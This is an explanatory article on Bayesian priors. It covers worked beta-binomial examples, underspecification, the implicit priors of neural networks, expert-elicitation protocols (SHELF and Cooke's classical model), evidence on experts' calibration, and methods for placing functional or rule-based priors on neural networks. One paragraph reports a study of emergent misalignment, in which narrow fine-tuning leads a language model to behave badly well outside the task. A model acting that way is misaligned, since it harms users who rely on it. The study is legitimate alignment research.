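# Using human judgement to set or revise priors for learned probabilistic models

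## What is a prior, and where is the prior in a trained neural network?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, or over a model's unknown quantities (its parameters), before the analyst takes the data at hand into account. Data alone seldom single out one hypothesis, so every method that learns from data relies on something like a prior, even if nobody has written it down. Statisticians have been asking experts for priors since the 1960s, a practice called prior elicitation. Paul Christiano made a separate proposal, imitative generalisation, in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. It would search for background claims that people find plausible and that help them predict the data. Papers on one approach seldom cite papers on the other, but both approaches start from Bayes' rule.

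### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Write θ for a hypothesis, or for one setting of a model's parameters, and D for the data. The prior is p(θ). The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the prior updated on the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator is a normalising constant, the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. It is also the probability of the data averaged over the prior, so statisticians call it the marginal likelihood. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) describes how to predict a new case by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability.

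Suppose an analyst fits a Beta(4, 9) prior for a new treatment's success rate, θ, to a clinician's stated judgements. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b), so the clinician expects the treatment to work in about 31% of patients. A trial then finds 12 successes in 20 patients. The likelihood is proportional to θ^12 (1−θ)^8, and multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(16, 17), with a mean of 0.48. With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the same data would give a Beta(13, 9) posterior, with a mean of 0.59.

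The gap arises because the Beta(4, 9) prior counts as much as 13 imaginary patients, four of them successes, which is a lot compared with 20 real ones. With 200 patients the prior has much less influence, and after 120 successes the two posterior means are 0.58 and 0.60. Given enough data, two people who start with very different priors end up with similar posteriors.

### When more data do not help

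That comfort depends on the data being able to tell the hypotheses apart. For any two hypotheses the normalising constant cancels, and Bayes' rule becomes a statement about ratios:

p(θ₁ | D) / p(θ₂ | D) = [p(D | θ₁) / p(D | θ₂)] × [p(θ₁) / p(θ₂)]

The last factor is the prior ratio. If both hypotheses fit the training data equally well, the likelihood ratio is one and the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio, no matter how many more observations of the same kind are added. This is harmless while the hypotheses make the same predictions, but it matters under distribution shift, when people use the model on cases that differ from the training data and the hypotheses make different predictions.

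D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate of transmission and D is now the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. With the first pair, each infected person initially infects three others, and about 30% of the population in the model is ill at the peak. With the second, each initially infects 1.4 others on average, and the peak is below 5%. In D'Amour and colleagues' own example, two settings fit the early data identically but have peaks orders of magnitude apart.

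They also fitted the model by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks, and found that the starting value of D determined which pair the fit returned. That starting value acted as a prior, although nobody had stated it as one.

The same team found the pattern in real genetic data. They built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts pressure inside the eye, each based on a different selection of one genetic variant from every cluster of nearly interchangeable ones. The versions performed about equally well on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and a version's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

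How often this happens in practice is less settled. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports several shifts in image classification where accuracy on the new data rises in step with accuracy on the old, along with some obvious exceptions, and calls the evidence for underspecification in vision nuanced. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test sets with naturally occurring shifts, mostly found that results varied between training runs by similar amounts on familiar and shifted data, with average standard deviations of 2.0% and 2.6% when two special cases are excluded. *WILDS* suggests this may be because the collection includes training data from several domains and a shifted validation set. So the danger is greatest when the training data come from a single setting and no examples are available from the new one.

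### The prior inside a neural network

A neural network computes its output from adjustable numbers called weights, often many more of them than there are training examples. Countless settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and something has to select among them. The selection comes from the network's implicit prior, the preference for some functions over others that its architecture and training build in without anyone stating it. (Some alignment researchers see a safety problem in that.)

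Weight decay is one part of the prior that is easy to write down. This common technique adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training error, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A Gaussian prior on the weights, centred on zero with variance σ², has a negative logarithm of ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. If the training error is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, then minimising error plus penalty finds the peak of the posterior under that prior, with λ = 1/(2σ²). *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) accordingly classes weight decay as a soft bias, which steers training towards certain solutions while leaving the others reachable. A hard bias, such as an architectural constraint, makes those other solutions unreachable.

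A Gaussian prior on weights is less neutral than it may look. Fortuin explains that in a space of very many dimensions, a standard Gaussian puts almost all its probability on a thin spherical shell, which seldom reflects anything a person knows. People don't hold opinions about individual weights either, but they can judge the function that the network computes. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) points out that the choice of weight prior affects the distribution over functions in an uncontrolled way.

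Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured that distribution in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They define a network's prior P(f) as the probability that it computes the function f when its weights are drawn at random from the distribution used to initialise training. They studied the 2^128 functions that assign yes or no to each of the 128 possible seven-bit strings. Sampling a network's weights 100 million times, they found that P(f) falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes harder to compress, so simple functions come up far more often than complicated ones.

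When a network fits all its training labels, the likelihood is one for every function that agrees with them and zero for the rest. The posterior over the functions that agree is therefore the prior, rescaled to sum to one. With 64 of the 128 labels in the training set, about 2 × 10^19 functions agree with them, and a learner that picks uniformly at random among those functions does no better than chance on the other 64 labels.

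Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias towards simplicity was responsible for good predictions by widening the distribution of initial weights, which weakened the bias. Errors on simple targets rose markedly, even though the weakened network still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. The remaining bias was too weak because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. Unless the prior probability of each function falls about as fast, the complicated functions together receive most of the probability.

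The philosophical paper *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the general strategy of such accounts is to postulate an implicit bias towards simplicity, which breaks the tie between solutions that fit equally well. The seven-bit experiment goes further by varying the bias and shows how the errors change, though only in a toy system. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) cautions that proofs for the usual mathematical characterisations of implicit bias hold largely in restricted settings and do not carry over directly to deep networks.

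Sampling weights at random shows the part of the prior that comes from the architecture. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, may add another part. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, separated the two in small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many of the networks that fit the training data perfectly reach each level of test accuracy, which gives the typical accuracy of one picked at random. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, this was 28.5% for their base model, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as data grew, though not at every step for every network. Mingard and colleagues had cited evidence that trained networks follow the random-sampling posterior to a first approximation. These results suggest that the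 approximation is poor when there is little data, which is also when a prior matters most. Whether the same holds for large networks with ordinary weights is an open question.

The choice of optimiser can affect the function a network learns even when it barely changes accuracy. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained networks to forecast the volatility of American shares, giving different optimisers the same initial weights and the same order of data. In eleven of twelve comparisons, forecasts from two different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than forecasts from repeated runs of either one. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. A linear model had the lowest error in the whole comparison, using inputs that people had designed from averages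 of past volatility over chosen periods.

Developers train a language model on a large body of text before fine-tuning it on a narrower task, so the earlier training acts as another source of prior for the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied cases where narrow fine-tuning produces bad behaviour well outside the task. They found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that the fine-tuning data left much of the model's behaviour undecided and that the model's state before fine-tuning determined the rest.

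### Default, elicited and learned priors

Some priors, called default priors, come from a rule. *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors* (Bickel, 2020) describes them as "automatically determined by the application of some algorithm" and as representing no one's beliefs. The flat prior in the treatment example is a default prior. Such a prior can leave out relevant knowledge. In Bickel's example, a machine assembles shapes at random until it happens to make a die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. The default prior gives each die a probability of one fifth, but anyone who knew how the machine worked would favour the dice with fewer sides, because they take fewer coincidences to build.

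An elicited prior is built from people's stated judgements, like the clinician's Beta(4, 9). Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) write in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that an expert usually supplies knowledge of the subject and an analyst turns it into a distribution. They add that practitioners seldom use the formal methods because general techniques, convenient software and convincing success stories are lacking. They also warn against the common substitute, a prior so wide that it is practically flat, because it causes problems in the posterior.

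A learned prior is a prior estimated from earlier data, such as previous trials of similar drugs. Neural networks can also have learned priors. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks after ordinary training and found patterns that the standard Gaussian prior lacks, such as correlations between neighbouring weights in image-processing layers. Priors with those patterns improved performance on several image-classification datasets.

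Under this division, the implicit prior of a freshly initialised network is an unexamined default, while a pre-trained language model's prior is largely learned. Neither is elicited, although engineers' judgement affects both through the choice of architecture.

### Scoring a prior

A prior's predictions can be scored against data that played no part in building it. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the prior gave to the observed result. Higher scores are better, and forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. In the treatment example, the flat prior gave each of the 21 possible results of the 20-patient trial a probability of 1/21, or 0.048, while Beta(4, 9) gave the observed result 0.026. The flat prior therefore scored higher, at −3.04 against −3.65. Had there been 6 successes, Beta(4, 9) would have given that result a probability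 of 0.119 and scored well above the flat prior. A single trial is weak evidence about which prior is better.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When an expert gives 90% ranges for many quantities, about nine in ten of the quantities should fall inside their ranges. Assessing calibration therefore requires many cases. An expert can be well calibrated but still of little use if they always give very wide ranges. The log score penalises both this vagueness and misplaced confidence.

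For a network, the counterpart of the log score is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which here is the probability that random weights reproduce all the training labels. Mingard and colleagues give an upper bound of roughly −ln P(S)/m on the error rate for new cases, where P(S) is that probability and m is the number of training examples. If the prior makes all labellings equally likely, 64 yes-or-no labels have a probability of 2^−64 and the bound is 0.69, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from random guessing. Fortuin warns that marginal likelihoods can mislead when the prior is badly wrong.

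Scores of this kind are also limited by the data used to compute them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) notes that held-out samples from the training distribution cannot distinguish between functions that are all near-optimal on it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, such samples cannot reliably guide the choice of a model for shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which test a model on inputs designed to reveal the differences that matter in use. In the second week of an epidemic, nobody has data from the peak to test on, so the choice between the two forecasts depends on what physicians already know about how long patients stay infectious.

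## How is an expert's judgement turned into a prior, and how accurate is the result?

Physicians may know roughly how long patients stay infectious, but few could express that knowledge as a probability distribution. Statisticians have developed protocols to help them. These specify what the analyst asks, in what order, and how to turn the answers into a distribution. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and most of the effort goes into the questions, because people make predictable mistakes when they judge probabilities.

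### The SHELF protocol

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, at the University of Sheffield. It is a package of documents, templates and software for eliciting distributions from a group of experts. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a SHELF workshop he ran in July 2014 for a British government project on the demand for health services in 2035. One quantity of interest was the percentage change by 2035 in the rate of long-term physical illness among people aged 85 and over. The five experts included an epidemiologist, a director of public health and a statistician who modelled chronic disease.

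Preparation took the whole morning. The experts reviewed a dossier of the relevant evidence, which is meant to stop people relying on whatever they remember most easily. O'Hagan trained them in the kinds of judgement they would make and led a practice elicitation. The group then agreed on an exact definition of the quantity, since experts who interpret a question differently will seem to disagree about the answer.

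Each expert next made judgements in private, beginning with a lower and an upper bound chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator asked the experts to imagine a report that the true value lay just outside these bounds, and to widen the range if they could believe it. Starting with the extremes makes people consider all the possibilities before they settle on a best guess, which helps to prevent ranges that are too narrow.

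The experts then gave a median, which the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below, and two quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. The questions are ordered to limit anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to a number already mentioned.

SHELF also has a "roulette" method, in which the expert distributes counters among about ten ranges of values. People find it easy, but O'Hagan prefers quartiles because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. He asked participants in a training course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single bottom category, "less than 60", gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw the same range split in two gave the two parts a total of 0.104. The sample was small, but the difference is in the direction expected from earlier psychological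 research.

Once everyone has finished, the facilitator reveals the private judgements and asks the experts to explain their differences, referring to the dossier where possible. The facilitator has to draw out quiet members, restrain dominant ones and stop people repeating themselves. The experts rarely end up with identical beliefs, but the protocol only requires them to agree on what a rational impartial observer might believe after seeing their judgements and hearing the discussion. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, groups have never failed to agree on this.

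At this stage O'Hagan changes the form of the question. He picks three values and asks for the probability that the quantity lies above or below each, because if he asked for another median, the experts might just negotiate a compromise between their own medians. In the 2014 workshop the group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down. He concedes that readers of the record will be right to wonder whether the final judgement is defensible. When a group ends up more certain than its members were, they may have learnt from the discussion, or they may just have talked each other into agreeing.

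### Fitting a distribution to the answers

Suppose the clinician from the treatment example gives quartiles of about 0.22 and 0.39 for the success rate, with a median of 0.30. A success rate must lie between zero and one, so a beta distribution is a natural choice. If F(x) is the probability that the fitted distribution gives to rates below x, the analyst can look for the values of a and b that minimise

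[F(0.22) − 0.25]² + [F(0.30) − 0.50]² + [F(0.39) − 0.75]².

With a = 4 and b = 9, the three probabilities are 0.26, 0.51 and 0.75. The analyst usually can't match all three answers exactly, because there are only two numbers to adjust.

The fitted curve implies things that the clinician never stated, so the analyst reports some of them back. Beta(4, 9) gives a probability of about one in twenty to a success rate below 0.12, and about the same to a rate above 0.53. If the clinician finds either absurd, the analyst changes the answers or the type of curve. In the 2014 workshop O'Hagan first tried a symmetrical distribution, which the group rejected because it did not capture the skew in their judgements. He pointed out that the replacement ruled out any fall of more than 2%, and the experts decided to accept this.

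The prior's weight of 13 patients is inferred from the distance between the clinician's quartiles, and it is very sensitive to that distance. If the quartiles were half as far apart, at about 0.26 and 0.34, the best-fitting beta distribution would be close to Beta(16, 37), which counts as much as 53 patients. After 12 successes in 20 patients, the posterior mean would then be 0.38 instead of 0.48. Moderate overconfidence or underconfidence can therefore distort the posterior as much as an error in the expert's best guess.

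### Asking about outcomes instead of parameters

A clinician can think about a success rate directly, but many parameters are harder to think about, such as the coefficients in a regression with several interacting variables. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) distinguish between structural elicitation, in which the analyst asks about the parameters, and predictive elicitation, in which the analyst asks about things the expert could observe. They note that the predictive approach is more complex and takes longer, because the analyst has to work backwards from the expected observations to a prior that would produce them.

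In the treatment example, the analyst could ask the clinician how many of the next 20 patients will recover. Under a Beta(4, 9) prior, the median of that number is 6 and the quartiles are 4 and 8. The number is uncertain partly because the clinician doesn't know the success rate, and partly because recoveries would vary by chance even if the rate were known. Only the first source of uncertainty belongs in the prior, so the analyst has to separate the two.

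It can be difficult to tell from an expert's answers how much weight a prior should have. Beta(40, 90) has the same mean as Beta(4, 9) but ten times the weight, equivalent to 130 patients rather than 13. It predicts quartiles of 5 and 8 with a median of 6, which differs from the prediction of Beta(4, 9) by one patient in one answer. Asking about 200 future patients would help, because chance variation would then be much smaller relative to uncertainty about the rate.

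For complicated models, nobody can do the backward step by hand. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, present a software package that does it by simulation. The analyst supplies a model that can generate artificial data and, usually, a family of priors with adjustable settings, λ. (The package can also use a neural network to represent a prior with no fixed shape.) The program draws parameter values from the current prior, simulates outcomes from them, and calculates the same summaries that the expert gave, such as the quartiles of the outcome in each group of patients. It then computes a loss,

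L(λ) = Σ wₘ Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ),

where t̂ₘ is the expert's m-th answer, tₘ(λ) is the corresponding summary of the simulated data, Dₘ measures the discrepancy between them and wₘ is its weight. Gradient descent adjusts λ to reduce the loss, and the program repeats the cycle until the loss settles, ideally near zero.

A loss near zero means the prior reproduces the expert's answers, but other priors may reproduce them equally well. Bockting and Bürkner explain that the answers are typically too few to determine a single prior. They suggest running the search several times from different starting points and asking the expert to judge the resulting priors. If some look implausible, the analyst needs to ask more questions. If all look plausible, the analyst can choose one or average them.

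When there are several unknown quantities, a separate prior for each is enough only if learning one quantity would not change the expert's view of the others. Otherwise, the analyst also has to elicit how the quantities depend on each other. In one SHELF method, the analyst asks the expert for the probability that two quantities will both turn out above their medians or both below. With three or more quantities, the answers for different pairs may contradict one another. O'Hagan considers methods that fit a standard family of distributions to be unreliable for more than four or five dependent quantities.

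He prefers to rewrite the problem in terms of quantities that the expert regards as independent. In the 2014 project, the number of illnesses in 2035 was calculated by multiplying the 2012 rate per thousand, the future population and the change in the rate. The first two had good data or official projections, so the experts only had to judge the change.

### Combining several experts

A group discussion that ends in an agreed distribution, as in SHELF, is one way to combine experts. The alternative is to keep their distributions separate and combine them with a formula. The simplest formula is a weighted average,

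p(θ) = w₁p₁(θ) + w₂p₂(θ) + … + wₙpₙ(θ),

in which the weights sum to one. With equal weights, each of five experts contributes a fifth of the final distribution.

Analysts have to average the experts' probabilities. Some average the experts' quartiles instead, which gives a different result. Suppose one expert's distribution is a bell curve centred on 0.2 and another's is a bell curve centred on 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of about 0.21, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging the quartiles gives a single narrow peak at 0.4, a value that both experts consider almost impossible. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that distributions built by averaging in this way failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18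 of 33 studies.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, sets the weights by testing the experts. Besides the quantities of interest, experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. They typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. If pᵢ are these expected shares and sᵢ the observed shares over N questions, the method uses the statistic

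2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and asks how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. That probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. Suppose that the true values of ten seed questions fall into the four ranges in the numbers 1, 4, 4 and 1. The score is about 0.83. If the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten true values lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, it is about 0.002.

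The method bases each expert's weight on the product of this score and a measure of information, which is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. Statistical accuracy varies much more than information, so an expert cannot earn a high weight just by giving narrow ranges. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, which often leaves one or two experts with nearly all the influence.

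O'Hagan objects that a distribution produced by a formula represents nobody's beliefs, whereas one from a SHELF workshop represents, at least notionally, those of the impartial observer. Cooke's supporters can answer that a distribution with a good record is useful regardless of whose beliefs it represents. Discussion also has weaknesses that a formula avoids, such as junior experts deferring to senior ones. The Delphi method is a compromise in which experts see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and revise their own before the analyst averages them.

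O'Hagan thinks nobody can say which protocol is the most accurate. A proper test would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and enough questions whose answers later became known. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared equal weights, Cooke's method and SHELF on an elicitation for a clinical trial. Such a comparison can show how much the resulting priors differ, but one trial is not enough to rank the methods.

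### How accurate are experts' distributions?

The best-known finding is that people's ranges are too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, perhaps as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the expert's best guess, 65% coverage means the real spread is about 2.1 times as large as stated. The weight of a beta prior falls roughly with the square of its spread, so a prior fitted to such intervals with a nominal weight of 13 patients should have a weight of only two or three.

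Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from how researchers choose their questions. Many experiments have used facts from reference books, such as the lengths of rivers, and researchers may unconsciously pick facts with surprising answers. Asking for a 95% interval may also be a problem. O'Hagan asked people to imagine driving a customer to an airport and to give an upper limit for the journey time. Some gave a limit they were 95% sure of, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of. Both groups' limits averaged about 90 minutes. People seem to have taken both phrases to mean "very likely", so O'Hagan distrusts methods that depend on extreme percentiles, including Cooke's.

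Studies of working experts avoid the artificial setting, though the analyst still chooses the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 professional applications of Cooke's method between 2006 and March 2015, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The panels had 4 to 21 members, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. In their 2017 paper, Colson and Cooke report that the best expert's accuracy score within a panel was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. This ratio exaggerates the difference between experts, because the scores shrink very quickly as errors accumulate. Even so, an analyst who consults one expert without using seed questions is more likely than not to get a badly calibrated one.

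Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) interviewed six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, two each from social psychology, cognitive neuroscience and developmental psychology. They used a version of the counters-in-bins method to ask each expert what a "small-to-medium" effect would look like in their field. For the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations, the peaks of the six priors ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Three experts put more than 70% of their probability above 0.5, the conventional value for a medium effect.

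Stefan and colleagues then used the six priors to re-analyse 1,710 published tests, half of them comparisons of means and half correlations. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the data if there is an effect, averaged over the prior for the effect's size, divided by the probability of the data if there is no effect. Values above one favour an effect.

The result could depend heavily on the choice of expert, as an invented example shows. Two experts give bell-curve priors with standard deviations of 0.1, one centred on 0.1 and the other on 0.6. A study of about 400 people then finds a difference of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1. The first prior gives a Bayes factor of about 4 in favour of an effect. The second gives about 10 to 1 against, because 0.2 is closer to zero than to 0.6. With more data, the two posteriors for the size of the effect would become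 similar, but the Bayes factors would not converge.

The prior had less influence in the real tests. Stefan and colleagues conclude that the choice of prior affects the Bayes factor but does not necessarily change the qualitative conclusion of a test. Four of their six experts gave fairly similar priors, which probably made the conclusions more consistent. Their study measures disagreement between experts but provides little evidence about their accuracy, because they asked about effects in general, whereas an ordinary elicitation would ask about the particular effect under study. They recommend running the analysis separately with each expert's prior. If the conclusion is the same every time, the disagreement does not matter for that decision.

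### How much do training, feedback and weighting help?

Defenders of elicitation reply that careless questioning produces many of these errors, and that a good protocol reduces them. Some of the evidence for training comes from failures. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a Delphi elicitation with probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions. Their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them, and the experience led to an online training course. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* lists feedback among the strategies for reducing bias that have consistent support. This is evidence about the direction of the effect, but O'Hagan gives no figure for how far training or feedback would raise the 65% towards 95%, and he describes testing whole protocols as a neglected area of research.

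Analysts can also correct an expert's answers afterwards. Falconer and colleagues describe a technique that fits a statistical model to an expert's past estimates and the true values, then uses the model to adjust new estimates. The technique requires a record of past estimates, which most experts do not have.

The effect of weighting is easier to measure, because every application of Cooke's method includes seed questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies, scoring each combination by the product of its statistical accuracy and information. Performance weighting did better in 32 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. This test favours performance weighting, because it used the same seed questions that the weights had been chosen to do well on.

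For a fairer test, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting now did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.4. Depending on the panel, the performance-weighted score ranged from less than half the equal-weighted score to 7.5 times it.

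All of that advantage came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the weighted combinations had about twice the information of the equal-weighted ones but only about three quarters of their score for statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke regard this loss as small because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands. A decision-maker who expects no further data may prefer the narrower distribution. Equal weights look safer for a statistician who is about to update a prior with data from a small trial, because overconfidence would do more harm there.

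Earlier tests of the method gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which is not a statistically significant difference, and a later analysis of 40 studies by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng also found no significant difference. Both analyses removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and scored the result on the removed question.

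Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.2, and a coin has come up heads and tails equally often, so both experts deserve the same weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined probability of the missing tail is 0.32 when it should be 0.5. Removing a head lowers the probability of that head by the same amount. Over ten tosses, the product of these probabilities is about a hundred times smaller than it would be under equal weights. The objection is sound, although holding out 20% of the questions probably leaves some of the same bias. Cooke is also testing his own method, and doing so on seed questions rather than on the quantities people actually wanted to know, which analysts rarely get to observe.

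### Why few analysts use elicitation

Mikkola and colleagues consider the three obstacles above, the lack of general techniques, convenient software and success stories, about equally important. They base this partly on their own experience with people who build statistical models, and they say that not every claim has direct evidence behind it. The software is inconvenient because, for example, someone building a model in Stan, a popular programming language for Bayesian statistics, cannot open an elicitation tool from within it. Finding out whether elicitation improves real projects would require recruiting skilled people for work that can last weeks or months. Success stories are lacking partly because researchers have long avoided subjective priors for the sake of objectivity. Researchers trying to persuade a sceptical audience choose the simplest examples they can, which leave out elicitation,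 and others then copy those examples.

These obstacles reinforce each other. A persuasive demonstration would need good software and methods that can handle complex models, but funders have little reason to pay for either until someone has demonstrated their value. Packages such as elicito partly help, since they work with many kinds of model, although a Stan user would still have to rewrite the model in Python. Even with perfect software, elicitation would take a lot of the experts' time. In the 2014 project, five experts spent a full day producing distributions for three quantities.

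## How can human judgement set the prior of a neural network?

A clinician can give quartiles for a success rate but not for a neural network's individual weights. The usual Gaussian prior on those weights can also favour strange functions. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* illustrates this with networks of 2, 4 and 8 layers whose weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian. As the number of layers grows, the functions these networks compute tend towards horizontal lines. An analyst who chose the Gaussian to be neutral has in effect assumed that the inputs hardly affect the outcome.

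People can shape a neural network's prior in at least three ways without discussing its weights. They can state beliefs about the network's outputs, write a theory that generates practice data for it, or judge examples so that an analyst can fit a prior over hypotheses written in ordinary language.

### Priors over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives the function's values at any set of inputs a joint bell-curve distribution, and a formula called a kernel determines how closely the values at two inputs are related. A common kernel is

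κ(x, x′) = α² exp(−(x − x′)² / l²),

where α sets how far the function typically strays from its average and l, the lengthscale, sets how quickly it can change. Suppose a clinician expects a patient's risk to change gradually with age. If l is 10 years, the function's values at ages five years apart have a correlation of 0.78, while at ages 20 years apart the correlation is only 0.02. The clinician can look at curves drawn from this prior and say whether they wiggle too much.

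The method in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior* adjusts the prior on the weights until the network's functions resemble those of the Gaussian process. It measures the resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least average distance that samples from one distribution must move to match the other. The resulting priors gave better predictions than the alternatives across a wide range of tasks. The paper acknowledges that choosing a Gaussian process is a heuristic, with no theory showing that it is the best target. Smoothness and scale are also only a small part of what most experts know.

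### Rules about outputs

An expert may know something more specific, such as which patients need treatment. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn such rules into a prior. The expert names a region of inputs and the outputs allowed there. A program samples inputs x₁, …, x_T from that region, and the prior on the weights θ becomes proportional to

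p(θ) × g(f_θ(x₁)) × g(f_θ(x₂)) × … × g(f_θ(x_T)).

Here p(θ) is the usual Gaussian prior, f_θ(x) is the network's output for input x, and g is high for allowed outputs and low for forbidden ones. Weight settings that break the rule at the sampled inputs get lower prior probability, and nobody has to know which weights cause the violation.

The number of sampled inputs strongly affects the prior, because the formula treats each one as separate evidence. If g is ten times higher for allowed outputs than for forbidden ones, the formula penalizes a network that always breaks the rule, relative to one that always follows it, by a factor of 10^5 with five sampled inputs and 10^50 with fifty, even though the expert has given no more information. The analyst therefore has to choose the prior's weight as carefully as in an ordinary elicitation.

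Yang and colleagues tried the method on intensive care records, using a network to predict whether a patient needed treatment for low blood pressure. They gave the network two rules. One was to treat patients with high lactate and low bicarbonate, and the other was to treat those with high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output. They deliberately chose rules about kinds of patient rare in the 405,000 training examples. With the standard prior, the network broke the rules at 78% of the inputs sampled to test them, compared with 14% with the new prior.

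They describe this as an improvement without loss of predictive power, which slightly overstates the result. Accuracy on test patients fell from 73.8% to 70.6%, although the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.222 to 0.290.

This kind of prior discourages violations but does not rule them out. If a rule must hold, the analyst can draw many networks from the posterior and discard those that break it. In a small simulation, all 100 networks drawn under the standard prior broke the rule, so none would have been left. Under the new prior, which used just five sampled inputs, only 4% broke it.

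### Penalties, and data that override a rule

Some knowledge is easier to express as a score for how badly a prediction violates it. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024) calls this score φ. For a pendulum with friction, φ is how much more energy the predicted next state has than the current one, or zero if it has less. For a belief that risk never falls as lactate rises, φ could be the steepness of any downward slope in the predicted risk.

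The simplest way to use φ is as a penalty during training, which then minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ (1/k) Σ φ(f, x′ⱼ).

The first term is the average error on n labelled cases. The second is the average violation of the rule on k unlabelled cases, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much violations matter. Because both terms are averages, a fixed λ gives the rule as much influence after a million labelled cases as after a hundred, whereas a prior's influence fades. The penalty therefore suits a law of physics better than a belief that the expert would give up if enough data contradicted it. Such a belief is better expressed as a prior.

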